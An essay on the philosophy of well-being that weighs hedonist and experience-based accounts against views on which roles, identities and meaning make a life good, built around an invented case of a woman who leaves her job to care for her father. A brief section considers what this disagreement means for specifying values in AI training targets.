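# Whether value is constituted by experience or by the meanings and social roles people assign to their lives

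## The two views and what divides them

Philosophers use the word well-being for how good a life is for the person who lives it, and they disagree about what it consists of. On the experience view, only how experiences feel makes a life good or bad in itself, and some defenders add that goodness is itself a quality we feel. On the meaning view, the identities and social roles a person takes on, and the meanings she gives them, are at least part of what makes her life good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces hedonism, the best-known form of the experience view, to Plato's *Protagoras*. Aristotle, an early opponent, thought that living well meant exercising reason in accordance with the virtues, regardless of how much pleasure this brought.

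In an invented case, Mara has a job she enjoys, colleagues she likes and most evenings free. When her father falls ill, she leaves the job to look after him. Her days now feel worse. Her sleep is broken, the afternoons are long and dull, and she and her father often irritate each other. When friends ask whether she regrets it, she says that this is who she is and what her life is for. The loss of good feeling lasts, and over her whole life she feels worse on balance than if she had stayed at work, even after counting the guilt she would have felt and any later satisfaction. The two views disagree about whether leaving made her life better or worse for her.

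Many people live some version of this. In a joint report with the National Alliance for Caregiving, AARP (2025), the American organisation for people over fifty, estimated that there are 63 million family caregivers in the United States. About one in five said that caregiving had left them in fair or poor health. One of the people AARP interviewed, Jessica Guthrie, gave up a high-level job while caring for her mother, who has Alzheimer's disease. Seegert (2025), in *New caregiving report offers multiple story ideas for journalists*, notes that in the report's survey of some 7,000 caregivers, 51 per cent said the role gave them a strong sense of purpose and meaning, and about one in four felt completely alone. We cannot tell from these percentages how many people belong to both groups. Nor could we tell from any such survey, without further argument, whether a lonely caregiver with a strong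 sense of purpose is better or worse off than she was before she took on the role.

### What the question is asking

The question is about what is good for Mara. Philosophers sometimes call this prudential value, to distinguish it from moral value and beauty. Her father is presumably better off, and many people would admire her, but neither fact answers the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, while it remains open whether giving it was good for the donor. So one can coherently think that Mara did the right thing and that her life is worse for it.

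The question is also about what constitutes well-being, or what it consists in, as distinct from what causes or indicates it. A decent night's sleep may cause Mara to have a better morning, and her humming over the washing-up may indicate that she is having one, but nobody thinks her well-being consists in either. Philosophers often make the same point by speaking of intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself and not for what it leads to. Dependence is easy to mistake for constitution. How well someone is doing will depend on how their close friend is doing, but it does not follow that the friend's well-being is part of their own.

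Both sides accept that roles and feelings affect each other all the time. A new parent's moods change with the role, and a nurse worn out by her work may stop thinking of herself as a nurse. Suppose a study finds that people with a strong sense of purpose are also more cheerful. The finding fits both views, because defenders of the experience view will reply that purpose is valuable because it cheers people up, and defenders of the meaning view that cheerfulness is one of the things a worthwhile role tends to bring. To separate the views, one needs cases in which a person's feelings are better but their role is less worthwhile, or the reverse. This is why Mara's days have to feel worse, and why philosophers have invented much stranger cases, such as Robert Nozick's machine that supplies any experience one likes.

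### How much of a life experience covers

The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is its valence. According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, the value of a pleasure or pain depends only on how long it lasts and how intense it is. We can picture Mara's valence as a curve over time, above zero when she feels good and below zero when she feels bad. How well her life has gone is the area above the zero line minus the area below it. By that measure she is worse off, and what she tells her friends matters only through its effect on how she feels.

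A thoroughgoing hedonist also holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone else might agree that well-being consists in pleasure but think that pleasure is good for us because it fulfils our nature. The two would rank every life the same way but disagree about why some lives are better than others.

An experience view need not be hedonist, though. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, uses the name "experientialism" for any theory on which only experiential states have intrinsic value for a person. Such theories are also commonly called "mental-state theories". Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, defends one on which well-being can be increased not only by pleasure but also by the novelty of an experience, the experience of human compassion and a sense of self-understanding. Mara's days may be rich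 in compassion and self-understanding. But van der Deijl holds that these things count as long as the person enjoys the experiences, and especially if her balance of pleasure over pain is not low. If Mara's days are grim enough, these things will add little to her well-being even on his account.

It helps to set out the possible positions as four claims, running from the most weight on feeling to the least.

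1. *Only experience counts.* The felt character of experience is the only thing that makes a life good or bad in itself. This is the experience view.
2. *Nothing counts unless it is experienced.* A thing can be good or bad for someone only if it enters her experience. Philosophers call this the experience requirement.
3. *Meaning adds.* In a life that also has feeling in it, identities, roles and meanings contribute something good in themselves, over and above how they feel.
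4. *Meaning suffices.* Identities, roles and meanings can make a life good even if there is no feeling in it at all.

Some pairs of these go together and some do not.

| | Nothing counts unless it is experienced | Meaning adds | Meaning suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only experience counts** | Consistent (the requirement follows) | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| **Nothing counts unless it is experienced** | | Consistent, on a loose reading of the requirement | Contradictory |
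| **Meaning adds** | | | Consistent |

The experience view entails the experience requirement, because if experiences are the only goods, no good lies outside experience. Philosophers have often assumed that the converse also holds. Ben Bramble, whom van der Deijl quotes, argues first that if things must affect our experience to benefit us, that is probably because benefiting someone consists in affecting her experience. He then argues that, if so, it probably consists in affecting her pleasures and pains. Bramble takes this second step for granted, and van der Deijl's whole article argues against it.

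The first step is also open to doubt. Hawkins describes, without defending, what she calls the conditional value thesis. On this thesis, the things that have value for a person are facts about her life, but they have value for her only if she knows about them. The fact that Mara is looking after her father could then be good for her in itself, provided she knows she is doing it. This satisfies the experience requirement and still allows meaning to affect how good her life is for her.

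A stricter reading of the experience requirement closes this gap by holding that two lives that feel exactly alike from the inside must be equally good. A second Mara might have exactly the same experiences as the first while nursing a stranger who, unknown to her, is posing as her father. The conditional value thesis allows that the first Mara is better off, since she knows she is caring for her father and the second only believes it. On the strict reading, their lives must be equally good, which leaves almost no room for *Meaning adds*. Arguments about the experience requirement are therefore worth checking for which version they use.

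Giving feeling a large part in a good life does not commit anyone to the experience requirement either. Hawkins's example is the philosopher L. W. Sumner, for whom well-being is authentic happiness. Happiness, for Sumner, involves both judging one's life to be good and feeling good. It is necessary for well-being but not sufficient, because a happy person is worse off than she thinks if her happiness rests on false information or on values that are not really her own. Nobody, however, can be better off than she thinks. Sumner describes himself as restoring the experience requirement, but Hawkins points out that he violates it in its more usual sense, since facts a person never learns can count against her. Mara is an awkward case for Sumner because she judges her life good but does not feel good, and his account of happiness involves both.

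*Meaning suffices* is the hardest of the four to believe about human beings, and Mara's case does not require it, since she feels a great deal. A weaker, related view is more common. In *AI Wellbeing*, which applies theories of well-being to AI systems, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that some theories seem to let a thing add to your well-being even if it leaves you "utterly cold". A person left cold by something still has experiences, and she may be well aware of it. So one can accept that a numb, exhausted Mara gains something from her role while rejecting the idea that a being with no experience at all could gain anything.

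### Three things people call meaning

When Mara says what her life is for, she could be describing a feeling, making a judgement, or referring to something outside her own mind. "Meaning" can refer to any of these, and the dispute looks different depending on which one is meant.

The feeling of purpose resembles what the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, calls feelings of fulfilment, the opposite of boredom and alienation. These differ from the pleasure of a roller-coaster ride or a hot fudge sundae, and they often come mixed with stress and disappointment, as when someone cares for an ailing friend. A defender of the experience view can accept all of this and count fulfilment as one more good feeling. Wolf herself says that the advice to find your passion is a form of hedonism if the reason for following it is how fulfilled you will feel. In Mara's case,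 the total already includes any such feeling and is still down.

Judging that one's life matters is different from feeling that it does. Mara can hold that opinion when she feels nothing in particular. She can also be wrong about it, or have picked it up from relatives who expected a daughter to do the caring. The caregivers who reported a strong sense of purpose may have been describing a feeling or making a judgement of this kind, and the 51 per cent figure does not distinguish between the two.

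On Wolf's own account, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to engage actively with something that she cares about and that is worth caring about. Wolf borrows a case from Richard Taylor, who imagined the gods injecting Sisyphus with a substance that makes him love rolling his stone. Sisyphus now feels fulfilled and would no doubt say that his life matters, but Wolf thinks he still lacks something because the rolling achieves nothing. An assembly-line worker can have the opposite problem if he knows the work is valuable but can't identify with it. Mara does rather well by Wolf's test. Wolf rejects the idea that a meaningful life must serve something more important than oneself, partly because that would seem to exclude a life spent caring for a frail, ageing parent.

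Defenders of the meaning view must therefore decide whether the meanings people assign are enough or the connection has to be real. On the first version, Mara can hardly be mistaken, but on the second she could be, for instance if her father neither needed her nor wanted her there.

Even a real connection might not be good *for her*. Wolf says that when she visits her own brother in hospital, she does not believe the depressing hour is better for her, and that she goes out of love, not duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports wide agreement that meaning differs from both happiness and moral rightness. It adds that a person could apparently gain meaning while losing well-being overall, as people imagine Mother Teresa did. Defenders of the experience view can therefore easily reply that Mara's life has become more meaningful and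 also worse for her.

To resist that reply, a defender of the meaning view has to show that meaning counts towards well-being and is not a separate kind of value. Wolf calls meaningfulness something we have serious reason to want for ourselves and for those we care about. Stephen Darwall has suggested that what contributes to a person's welfare is just what one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. If both are right, meaning seems to be part of well-being. It is less clear whether a friend who cared about Mara would want *this* for her sake, and people who know a caregiver well may answer differently from one week to the next.

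Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what you want, while objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A meaning view can be either kind. It is a desire theory if it holds that a role matters because the person wants to live up to it, and an objective list theory if it counts filling the role well among the things that are good for people regardless.

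### What a machine would have to be told

Anyone who specifies the "human values" a machine should learn needs an answer to Mara's question, because a training target has to score behaviour. Suppose she asks an AI assistant whether to hire a caregiver and go back to work. A target based on how users feel over the following months favours hiring someone, while one based on how well the advice fits who users say they are leans towards telling her to stay. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, warns against training on a single stand-in for well-being such as happiness or productivity. It calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and reason about the trade-offs among them. That seems sensible, but the paper accepts that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an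 AI system means making a normative choice. An assistant that could set out both views for Mara would still have to weigh feeling against role if she asked what it recommended.

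## The argument that goodness is something we feel

Jeremy Bentham began his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that pain and pleasure determine both what we do and what we ought to do. He thought this starting point needed no proof and could not be given one. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick described pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable, and he argued that, on careful reflection, only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. His argument relied on intuition, the capacity to see that a principle is true by thinking about it, but many people who think carefully about friendship or knowledge seem to see that these are good in themselves too.

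Some modern hedonists offer what they consider a stronger argument, that we know pleasure is good in much the way we know a sound is loud, by having the experience and noticing what it is like. If they are right, we have a kind of evidence for the goodness of pleasure that we lack for the goodness of a role, and Mara's remark that caring for her father is what her life is for has no comparable support. These philosophers mostly write about what is good, full stop, rather than what is good for a particular person. But if pleasure is the only good thing, presumably nothing else could make Mara's life good for her.

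### Goodness as a felt quality

Hewitt's doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), argues that intrinsic goodness and badness are felt qualities. On her view, the positive quality in a pleasant feeling is goodness itself, whereas most hedonists say that pleasure has a certain feel and that whatever has this feel is good. She calls these qualities "normative qualia". "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for felt qualities, such as the redness one experiences when looking at a tomato. She finds the positive quality in pleasure, liking, happiness and peacefulness, and also in the feeling that life is meaningful, which on her view contains goodness rather than pointing to it elsewhere.

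She now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, and her dissertation became the book *The feeling of value* (2016), in which she argues that the view can explain where our concept of intrinsic value comes from and why we sometimes misapply it. A being that had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue some things and avoid others, but she writes in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that it would have no idea what it would be like for something to justify its pursuit. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that can be accurately described only as "good" and "bad". She takes the link between these qualities and goodness and badness to hold by definition, so she calls her view analytic hedonism.

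The view has a good answer to R. M. Hare, who doubted that objective value could make any difference. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one from which they had vanished, and pointed out that people in both would go on caring about the same things. Hewitt replies in a dissertation that Hare was picturing value as something hidden and unconnected to our concerns. If value is part of how pleasure and pain feel, everyone would notice its disappearance.

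G. E. Moore's 1903 open question argument is a more serious obstacle. Moore argued that whatever descriptive feature we pick as the meaning of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether things with that feature are good. Allan Gibbard turned this into a test. If "pleasant" and "good" meant the same, then "not everything pleasant is good" would be as absurd as "not everything pleasant is pleasant". Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad on the whole because of what it leads to, so it makes sense to say that not all pleasures are good. But she thinks it would be absurd to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

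She has chosen an easy case. Her definition also makes it a contradiction to say that a particular pleasure has no intrinsic goodness, as people do say about a torturer's enjoyment. She accepts that if the torturer's pleasure feels just as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, the two have equal intrinsic value, even though a disposition to enjoy torture is among the worst traits a person can have. She may be right about that, but those who disagree don't seem to have misunderstood the word "goodness". In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Neil Sinhababu, who shares her hedonism, rejects this part of her view. He thinks "famine is good" is false but makes sense, like "Gandhi lived in Finland", and is not a contradiction like "Gandhi wasn't related to his mother".

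### What kind of thing a pleasure is

The argument assumes that pleasant experiences have something in common that "goodness" names. Pleasure could be one distinctive feeling, like an itch. It could be a tone that many different feelings share, such as those of getting a massage and hearing good news. Or it could be an attitude, such as liking an experience for its own sake while having it, in which case pleasant experiences need not feel alike in any way.

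Fred Feldman, who thinks pleasure is an attitude, says that pleasures have "just about nothing in common phenomenologically", meaning in how they feel. The pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day, for example, probably shares no sensation with the pleasure of seeing a friend succeed. In *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, a 2022 podcast interview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, raised the same doubt about unpleasant experiences. He said it was not obvious to him that shame, loneliness, jealousy and physical pain all share one property.

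The usual reply is that valence is a dimension along which experiences vary, not an ingredient that we could pick out and inspect on its own. Loudness is a similar dimension of sound. A violin and a pneumatic drill sound nothing alike, and nobody can hear loudness by itself, yet every sound has some volume and we can compare sounds by how loud they are. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, credits the comparison with loudness to Shelly Kagan and makes the same point with brightness, which the experiences of seeing a lemon and seeing a sunny sky have in common.

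This reply shows that pleasures could differ enormously and still have something in common, but not that they do. We can turn down the volume of a sound without changing the tune. Something similar seems to happen with the tenth chocolate from the box, which tastes much like the first but pleases us less. But a defender of the attitude account will say that we like the same taste less. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated physical and mental pleasures on a common scale and then tended to make choices that gave them the highest total. These results fit a shared felt quality, but they also fit a shared attitude that comes in degrees. Rawlette also appeals to overlaps in how the brain handles physical pain and grief.

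If Feldman is right that pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways, Sinhababu can fall back on the view that each kind of pleasure has its own kind of goodness. That would save the claim that we feel goodness, but it would make it harder to add up the value of a life. Plotting Mara's days on a curve requires a single scale, and fondness for quiet evenings and pride at work might not trade off in any fixed ratio.

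The attitude account threatens hedonist realism more directly. Christine Korsgaard observes that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help someone in pain without changing the sensations, and she concludes that painfulness consists in our impulse to fight them. Sharon Street poses a dilemma for the realist. If a sensation can count as pain even when someone enjoys it, the realist must call an enjoyed sensation bad. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person reacts against it, its badness seems to come from that reaction.

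Rawlette agrees that the badness lies in the reaction, but she thinks the reaction is a feeling. Patients on morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but that they no longer mind it. On her account, they still have the sensations of bodily harm but have lost the felt badness that usually comes with them. She also argues that this felt badness can't be mere avoidance behaviour. As Hewitt's dissertation notes, people with severed spinal cords may pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus while reporting no pain. It can't be a plan to escape either, since newborns can't make plans and we still think they can suffer.

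Rawlette's most striking evidence comes from the doctor Paul Brand, who developed gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors signalled when patients were damaging themselves, but the patients carried on. When Brand's team switched to a painful signal in a part of the body that still had feeling, the patients preferred to turn the system off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a warning that we both feel and find motivating. The story supports that conclusion, but Hewitt's dissertation leaves open whether what motivates us is badness itself or some other felt quality that has the same effect.

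### Sinhababu's argument from disagreement

Rawlette's case rests on a claim about what "good" means. Sinhababu tries to reach hedonism without one, by asking which of our moral beliefs we have any right to keep. His argument starts out as an argument for scepticism:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about morality.
3. So people are widely mistaken about morality.
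4. When people are widely mistaken about a subject, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
5. If people are widely mistaken about morality, no process that produces moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

Sinhababu thinks that only one process is reliable. He calls it phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience and forming a belief about what it is like. When we attend to pleasure, he says, we find that it is good. He concludes that we should believe that pleasure is good, that displeasure is bad, and whatever follows from these claims, and suspend judgement about the rest of morality.

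In his opening premise, Sinhababu assumes that moral questions have objective answers. Some philosophers think that moral judgements express attitudes, or that moral truths depend on the standpoint of the person or society judging. On these views, two people can disagree without either being wrong. Sinhababu openly assumes that these views are false. His argument is therefore for people who already believe in objective moral facts and want to know which ones they can rely on.

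To show how much people disagree about morality, Sinhababu cites the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for sleeping with his mother's suitors, an act told as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. He adds slavery, the treatment of animals, and genocide, which many societies have practised with pride. He thinks such disputes often lead to differences over facts, rather than the reverse, because people who want to dominate others find it easy to believe that those others are stupid. He admits that nobody can say exactly how much disagreement the argument needs.

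He also has to explain the moral beliefs people share, and his example is also Mara's. Perhaps all cultures think people should provide for their elderly parents. If a reliable process produced that belief, we could keep it. But parents greatly influence their children's moral education, and he thinks this explains the agreement without assuming that anyone has insight into moral truth.

The demand for reliable processes is reasonable as far as it goes. Someone who learns that investors disagree wildly about which shares will do well should hold her own opinion loosely, unless she has an unusually good source. But it is hard to decide what counts as one process. Sinhababu treats ordinary moral intuition as a single broad process, so slaveholders' errors count against Mara's sense that her father matters. A more forgiving critic might separate people's judgements about those they know well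 from judgements that serve their own interests. Sinhababu concedes that nobody has a precise way to draw these lines, and he defends broad categories as the ones we ordinarily use.

The argument depends on introspection being reliable. In a later version, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu measures a process's reliability by the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, we should give its next belief a probability of 95.4 per cent, unless we know something more about that belief. Introspection is reliable on non-moral matters, such as how loud a sound seems, so he infers that it will also be reliable on the goodness of pleasure. He compares this to Galileo using a telescope to observe Jupiter after it had proved reliable for distant objects on Earth.

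But Sinhababu does not apply the same reasoning to moral intuition. Some philosophers say that we should trust intuition in ethics because it works in mathematics and logic. He answers that a good record elsewhere cannot rescue a process that has plainly failed in ethics, and he compares trusting it to trusting a compulsive gambler about the next spin of the roulette wheel because testimony is generally reliable. He would say that introspection has not failed in this way. Yet some people deny that certain pleasures are good. Sinhababu attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad, for instance, to guilt or disgust overriding what introspection shows. That may well be true of some people. But if we attribute every dissenting report to another process, introspection's clean record on value is little evidence that it is reliable.

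The original paper's conclusion is that we should doubt other moral facts without denying them. The later paper's conclusion, that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing, is much stronger. If we have no reliable way to find out whether love is good in itself, we have a reason to leave the question open. The claim that only experience counts therefore needs a further argument, such as one from simplicity, for thinking that love is not good in itself.

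### From feeling good to being worth pursuing

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith grants Rawlette and Sinhababu nearly all their claims about the mind, including that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we know it in a specially direct way. He then imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, readily agreeing that pleasure feels good. She has accepted a description of an experience without agreeing that anyone has a reason to bring it about.

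Rawlette can answer that the feeling and the goodness are the same thing by definition. But then, as Carlsmith points out, the argument depends on the definition, and we can't tell by introspection whether the definition is correct. Suppose a man is sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good, and equally sure that it would be wrong to force his neighbour into a more pleasant life against her will. A hedonist asks him to keep the first belief and drop the second. The hedonist's reason is a theory about how people acquire the concept of goodness, and the man has to assess it as he would any other piece of philosophy.

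Critics who reject moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers, make a related point by distinguishing two meanings of "pleasure is good". It can mean that, other things equal, there is nothing objectionable about pleasure and we often come to want it, which hardly anyone would dispute. It can also mean that we should seek as much pleasure as possible, that it is a mistake to leave any pleasure unvalued, and that no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself. This second claim is about how to treat pleasure in every part of life, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn it from the feeling itself. Someone might enjoy her pleasures as much as anybody, and be right about what pleasure is like, but still not care to work hard for millions of years of happiness, because she works hard out of attachment to particular people.

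The same critics suspect that the wish for realism is driving the argument. Someone looking for a moral theory that all careful thinkers could accept will be drawn to hedonism's simplicity and put up with its odd consequences. Simplicity is much less of a recommendation to someone who doesn't already believe that such a theory exists. This criticism seems fair against Sinhababu, who assumes objectivity at the outset. Rawlette, however, argues for taking realism seriously. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says that she doesn't know why she would still care about ethics if it were only a matter of preference, and that believing in objective value pushes people to correct their bias towards themselves and those close to them. That is a reason to hope that realism is true, and Hewitt's dissertation rightly uses it only as a reason to keep looking for a plausible version.

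Sinhababu's reply on maximising uses introspection only to establish that pleasure is goodness. He thinks it is a conceptual truth that a state of affairs is better, other things equal, the more goodness it contains. Together, these claims imply that more pleasure is better, other things equal, provided that the goodness we find in pleasure is the kind the conceptual truth is about. Carlsmith's nihilist doesn't accept that it is.

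Sinhababu tries to close the gap with what he calls the Universality Argument. He proposes that good things are those that every possible moral perceiver should be pleased about. He takes "should" to mean that the feeling would be accurate, as a perception can be. He argues that a pleasant feeling can be accurate for every possible perceiver only by resembling its object, just as my sadness for a friend is accurate if she is sad. Pleasure is what resembles a pleasant feeling, so he concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure.

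Resemblance is a natural standard of accuracy for empathy, because we empathise with feelings, but hope is usually about something other than a feeling. If Mara hopes that her father will recover, it would be odd to call her hope inaccurate just because his recovery lacks the pleasantness of her hope. Sinhababu prefers resemblance because other standards, such as tying accuracy to whatever usually causes the feeling, would give different answers for different perceivers. A sceptic could take this variation as a sign that no universal standard exists.

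Hedonists also have arguments that don't depend on realism. A world of tables and rocks, in which nobody feels anything, doesn't seem to matter. A world in which as many creatures as possible are in unbearable pain seems about as bad as a world could be, whatever else is true of it. Some hedonists add that if a thing is good by its own nature, it should be good even if it exists alone. True beliefs and contact with reality fail this test, since they seem worthless in a world without feeling.

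These are strong considerations against *Meaning suffices*, the claim that roles and meanings could make a life good even if it contained no feeling, but they are much weaker against *Meaning adds*. The example of the world of rocks doesn't rule out the conditional value thesis, on which a friendship might be good in itself provided that the friends can feel something. The example of unbearable pain is the most persuasive, but it concerns suffering, and what makes a life good need not be the opposite of what makes it bad.

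Hedonists sometimes complain that the word "pleasure" makes their view sound cruder than it is. Loving someone or doing the right thing can feel good in the same way as eating sweet fruit, and hedonists count all of these feelings as valuable.

### Valence as a representation of value

A different challenge comes from philosophers who accept that valence is real and important but think hedonists have misdescribed it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises his 2025 book on how we explain our actions, Peter Carruthers gives valence a role in nearly all decision-making. His earlier article, *Valence and Value* (2018), compares two accounts of what valence is. One treats it as an intrinsic quality of experience, as Rawlette needs it to be. The other treats it as a representation of value that a creature can have without any concept of goodness. After reviewing the empirical findings, Carruthers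 judges the representational account more plausible overall.

In a toothache, the throbbing represents something going on in the mouth, and on this account the unpleasantness represents that condition as bad. The experience presents the badness as belonging to the tooth. In *On Valence*, Carruthers holds more specifically that valence represents adaptive value, and he defends this against another rival view, that valence is a kind of command, either "more of this" or "less of this".

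If valence is a representation, it can be wrong. Sugar tastes good because it was worth having when food was scarce, and it still tastes good to someone it is making ill. More importantly for the hedonist, we would then learn from introspecting a pleasure that our mind is presenting something as good, but not that the pleasure itself is good, just as seeing a stick as bent doesn't make the experience bent. Rawlette accepts that pain can represent damage, but she holds that it does so through something that is bad in itself. We can't use the story of Brand's gloves to choose between the two accounts, because valence motivates us directly on both.

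None of this helps the meaning view much. Adaptive value concerns survival and reproduction, and what was good for Mara's ancestors in that sense may not benefit her. A hedonist could also accept the whole account and still hold that pleasant states are good in themselves, but introspection would no longer show this, so she would need another argument.

### Why roles and love seem good in themselves

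Hedonists who hold that only feelings are good in themselves must explain why so many other things seem to be. Their explanation starts with how we learn the concept. Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1726 that pleasure gives us our first idea of good, and that we then call good whatever tends to produce pleasure. On Carlsmith's reconstruction, Rawlette thinks we make the same kind of mistake about value as we make about colour when we take the redness in our experience to be a property of the tomato.

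Rawlette describes a second mistake. People often judge a situation by how they feel when they imagine it, but on her view what matters is how it feels to the people in it. Mara feels dread when she pictures her father alone with a stranger, and some peace when she pictures herself beside him. She may conclude that the role is good in itself. But these are feelings *about* the role and are no guide to its value, which for Rawlette depends on how the long afternoons actually feel to Mara and her father.

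The hedonist can add that treating love and loyalty as valuable in themselves usually makes people happier. People depend on one another, and someone who kept checking whether her friendships were giving her enough pleasure would probably soon lose them. So we would expect people to be deeply attached to their roles even if feelings were the only intrinsic goods.

The claim that we get the idea of goodness from pleasure is plausible as psychology, but it is weaker as an argument that roles are not good in themselves, because where we learn a concept doesn't settle what it applies to. A child who learns about numbers by counting her fingers makes no mistake when she goes on to count stars. Someone could likewise get the idea of goodness from pleasure and then correctly recognise it in a friendship. To show that this is an error, the hedonist has to fall back on the earlier arguments that we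 have reliable knowledge of the value of pleasure but not of friendship.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin read Rawlette a listener's case in which a couple have long been apart without knowing it. Each lives happily with a robot that passes for the other, and neither feels any worse for it. Rawlette said she was not sure this was terrible, and that if she would choose the real spouse, that might be only a preference. But she named love as the best objection to her view, saying, "If I have any doubt, that's where it is." She is strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has a value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them.

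She mostly sets the thought aside because she can't see how love could be valuable in itself, or how we could be responding to that value when we want love, though she allows that a wiser being might. If Carlsmith is right, hedonists haven't explained how we know that pleasure is worth promoting either. In that case, she has no better reason to distrust her feelings about love than her feelings about pleasure.

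## The argument that identities, roles and meanings make a life good

Rawlette could not see how love might be valuable in itself, and a defender of the meaning view has to explain how it could be. The defender needs a reason to think that Mara's life is good partly because of her role in looking after her father, and not just because of how the role makes her feel. Showing that people care about their roles is not enough, because hedonists agree that they do and have an explanation of why.

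The philosophers who have done most to develop an argument that identities, roles and meanings make a life good were mostly writing about something else, such as what it is to be an agent or where obligations come from. Their arguments often leave out the final step to a conclusion about well-being, so that step needs checking each time.

### Ranking one's own desires

In "What Is Human Agency?" (1985), the philosopher Charles Taylor contrasts two ways people judge their own desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks only which thing she wants more, as people usually do when they have time for a swim or lunch but not both. In strong evaluation, she also ranks her desires by their worth, as noble or base, brave or cowardly. When Mara's father calls out at three in the morning, she sometimes wants to pretend she is asleep. She thinks this desire is shabby, and she would still think so if ignoring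 him had no bad consequences for her.

Taylor coined the term "strong evaluation" in a 1976 paper, which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?". According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, a study of the idea's history, it runs through all his work, although he devoted only that text entirely to it. Arto Laitinen explains in *Human agents as strong evaluators* that Taylor thinks nobody can avoid strong evaluation, whether or not they believe they do it, so someone who insists that none of her desires is worthier than any other is wrong about herself. Some AI researchers have since tried to put the idea into a form that a machine can use.

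Taylor also claims that our interpretations of ourselves partly make us who we are. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), he calls man a "self-interpreting animal", for whom things have no meaning apart from his interpretation of them. Interpreting a feeling can therefore change it. If Mara comes to see her irritation with her father as grief, the irritation will probably change, and so will what she does about it. If she deceives herself about it, she will have a false belief, and the self-deception will also affect what she feels.

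This makes things harder for a hedonist who hopes to plot Mara's days on a curve without asking what she takes them to mean. But a hedonist can accept that Mara's interpretation shapes her feelings and still say that their value lies in how they feel. Taylor shows at most that Mara's ranking of her desires is part of who she is. To reach a conclusion about well-being, he would have to add that a person's life goes better for her the closer she comes to what she ranks highest. That is plausible, but Mara thinks caring for her father is worthy regardless of how she ranks it. She ranks it highly because she thinks it is worthy, and she could be mistaken about its worth.

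### Korsgaard's regress

Christine Korsgaard makes a more ambitious claim in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that all our reasons for acting come from our identities, and that these in turn rest on the value we place on being human. The argument is a regress, in which each answer to the question "why is that a reason?" invites the same question again until one answer stops it. Applied to Mara, it goes roughly like this:

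1. People can step back from their desires. When Mara wants to ignore her father's call, she can notice the desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to stay in bed.
2. The desire can't answer that question, and nor can a second desire, because she can ask the same thing about the second one.
3. She has to endorse or reject the desire on some principle, and the principle expresses how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing.
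4. Mara can question the identity too. Plenty of people stop treating the fact that they are someone's daughter as a source of reasons.
5. If she gave up every practical identity, she would have no reasons at all. Since a reflective being needs reasons in order to act, she could not act.
6. She needs some practical identity, then, and this need comes from being human, not from being a daughter. So if she takes any of her identities to give her reasons, she must also take her humanity to matter.
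7. She cannot step back from her humanity as she can from being a daughter, because she needs reasons even to ask whether it matters. The regress stops here.

Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable. She accepts that consistency alone would not make Mara value anyone else's humanity, because each person might treat their reasons as private. To rule this out, she borrows Wittgenstein's argument that there can be no private language, and claims that reasons, like the meanings of words, are shared.

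A common doubt is whether the end of the regress shows that Mara's humanity is valuable. She may be unable to act without regarding it as valuable, but a tennis player who can't play well without believing she will win may still lose. Korsgaard answers that "reason" and "good" are names for what survives reflection, so once Mara has reflected as far as she can, there is nothing further for her to be wrong about. A realist such as Rawlette would reject this, since she thinks value was there to be felt before anybody reflected on it.

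It is also unclear how far the argument applies to well-being. Korsgaard is writing about reasons and obligations, though she defines practical identity partly in terms of finding one's life worth living. She also says that a person who betrays the identities that matter most to her is "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". On that reading, when Mara says that this is who she is, she is referring to something without which she couldn't value her life at all.

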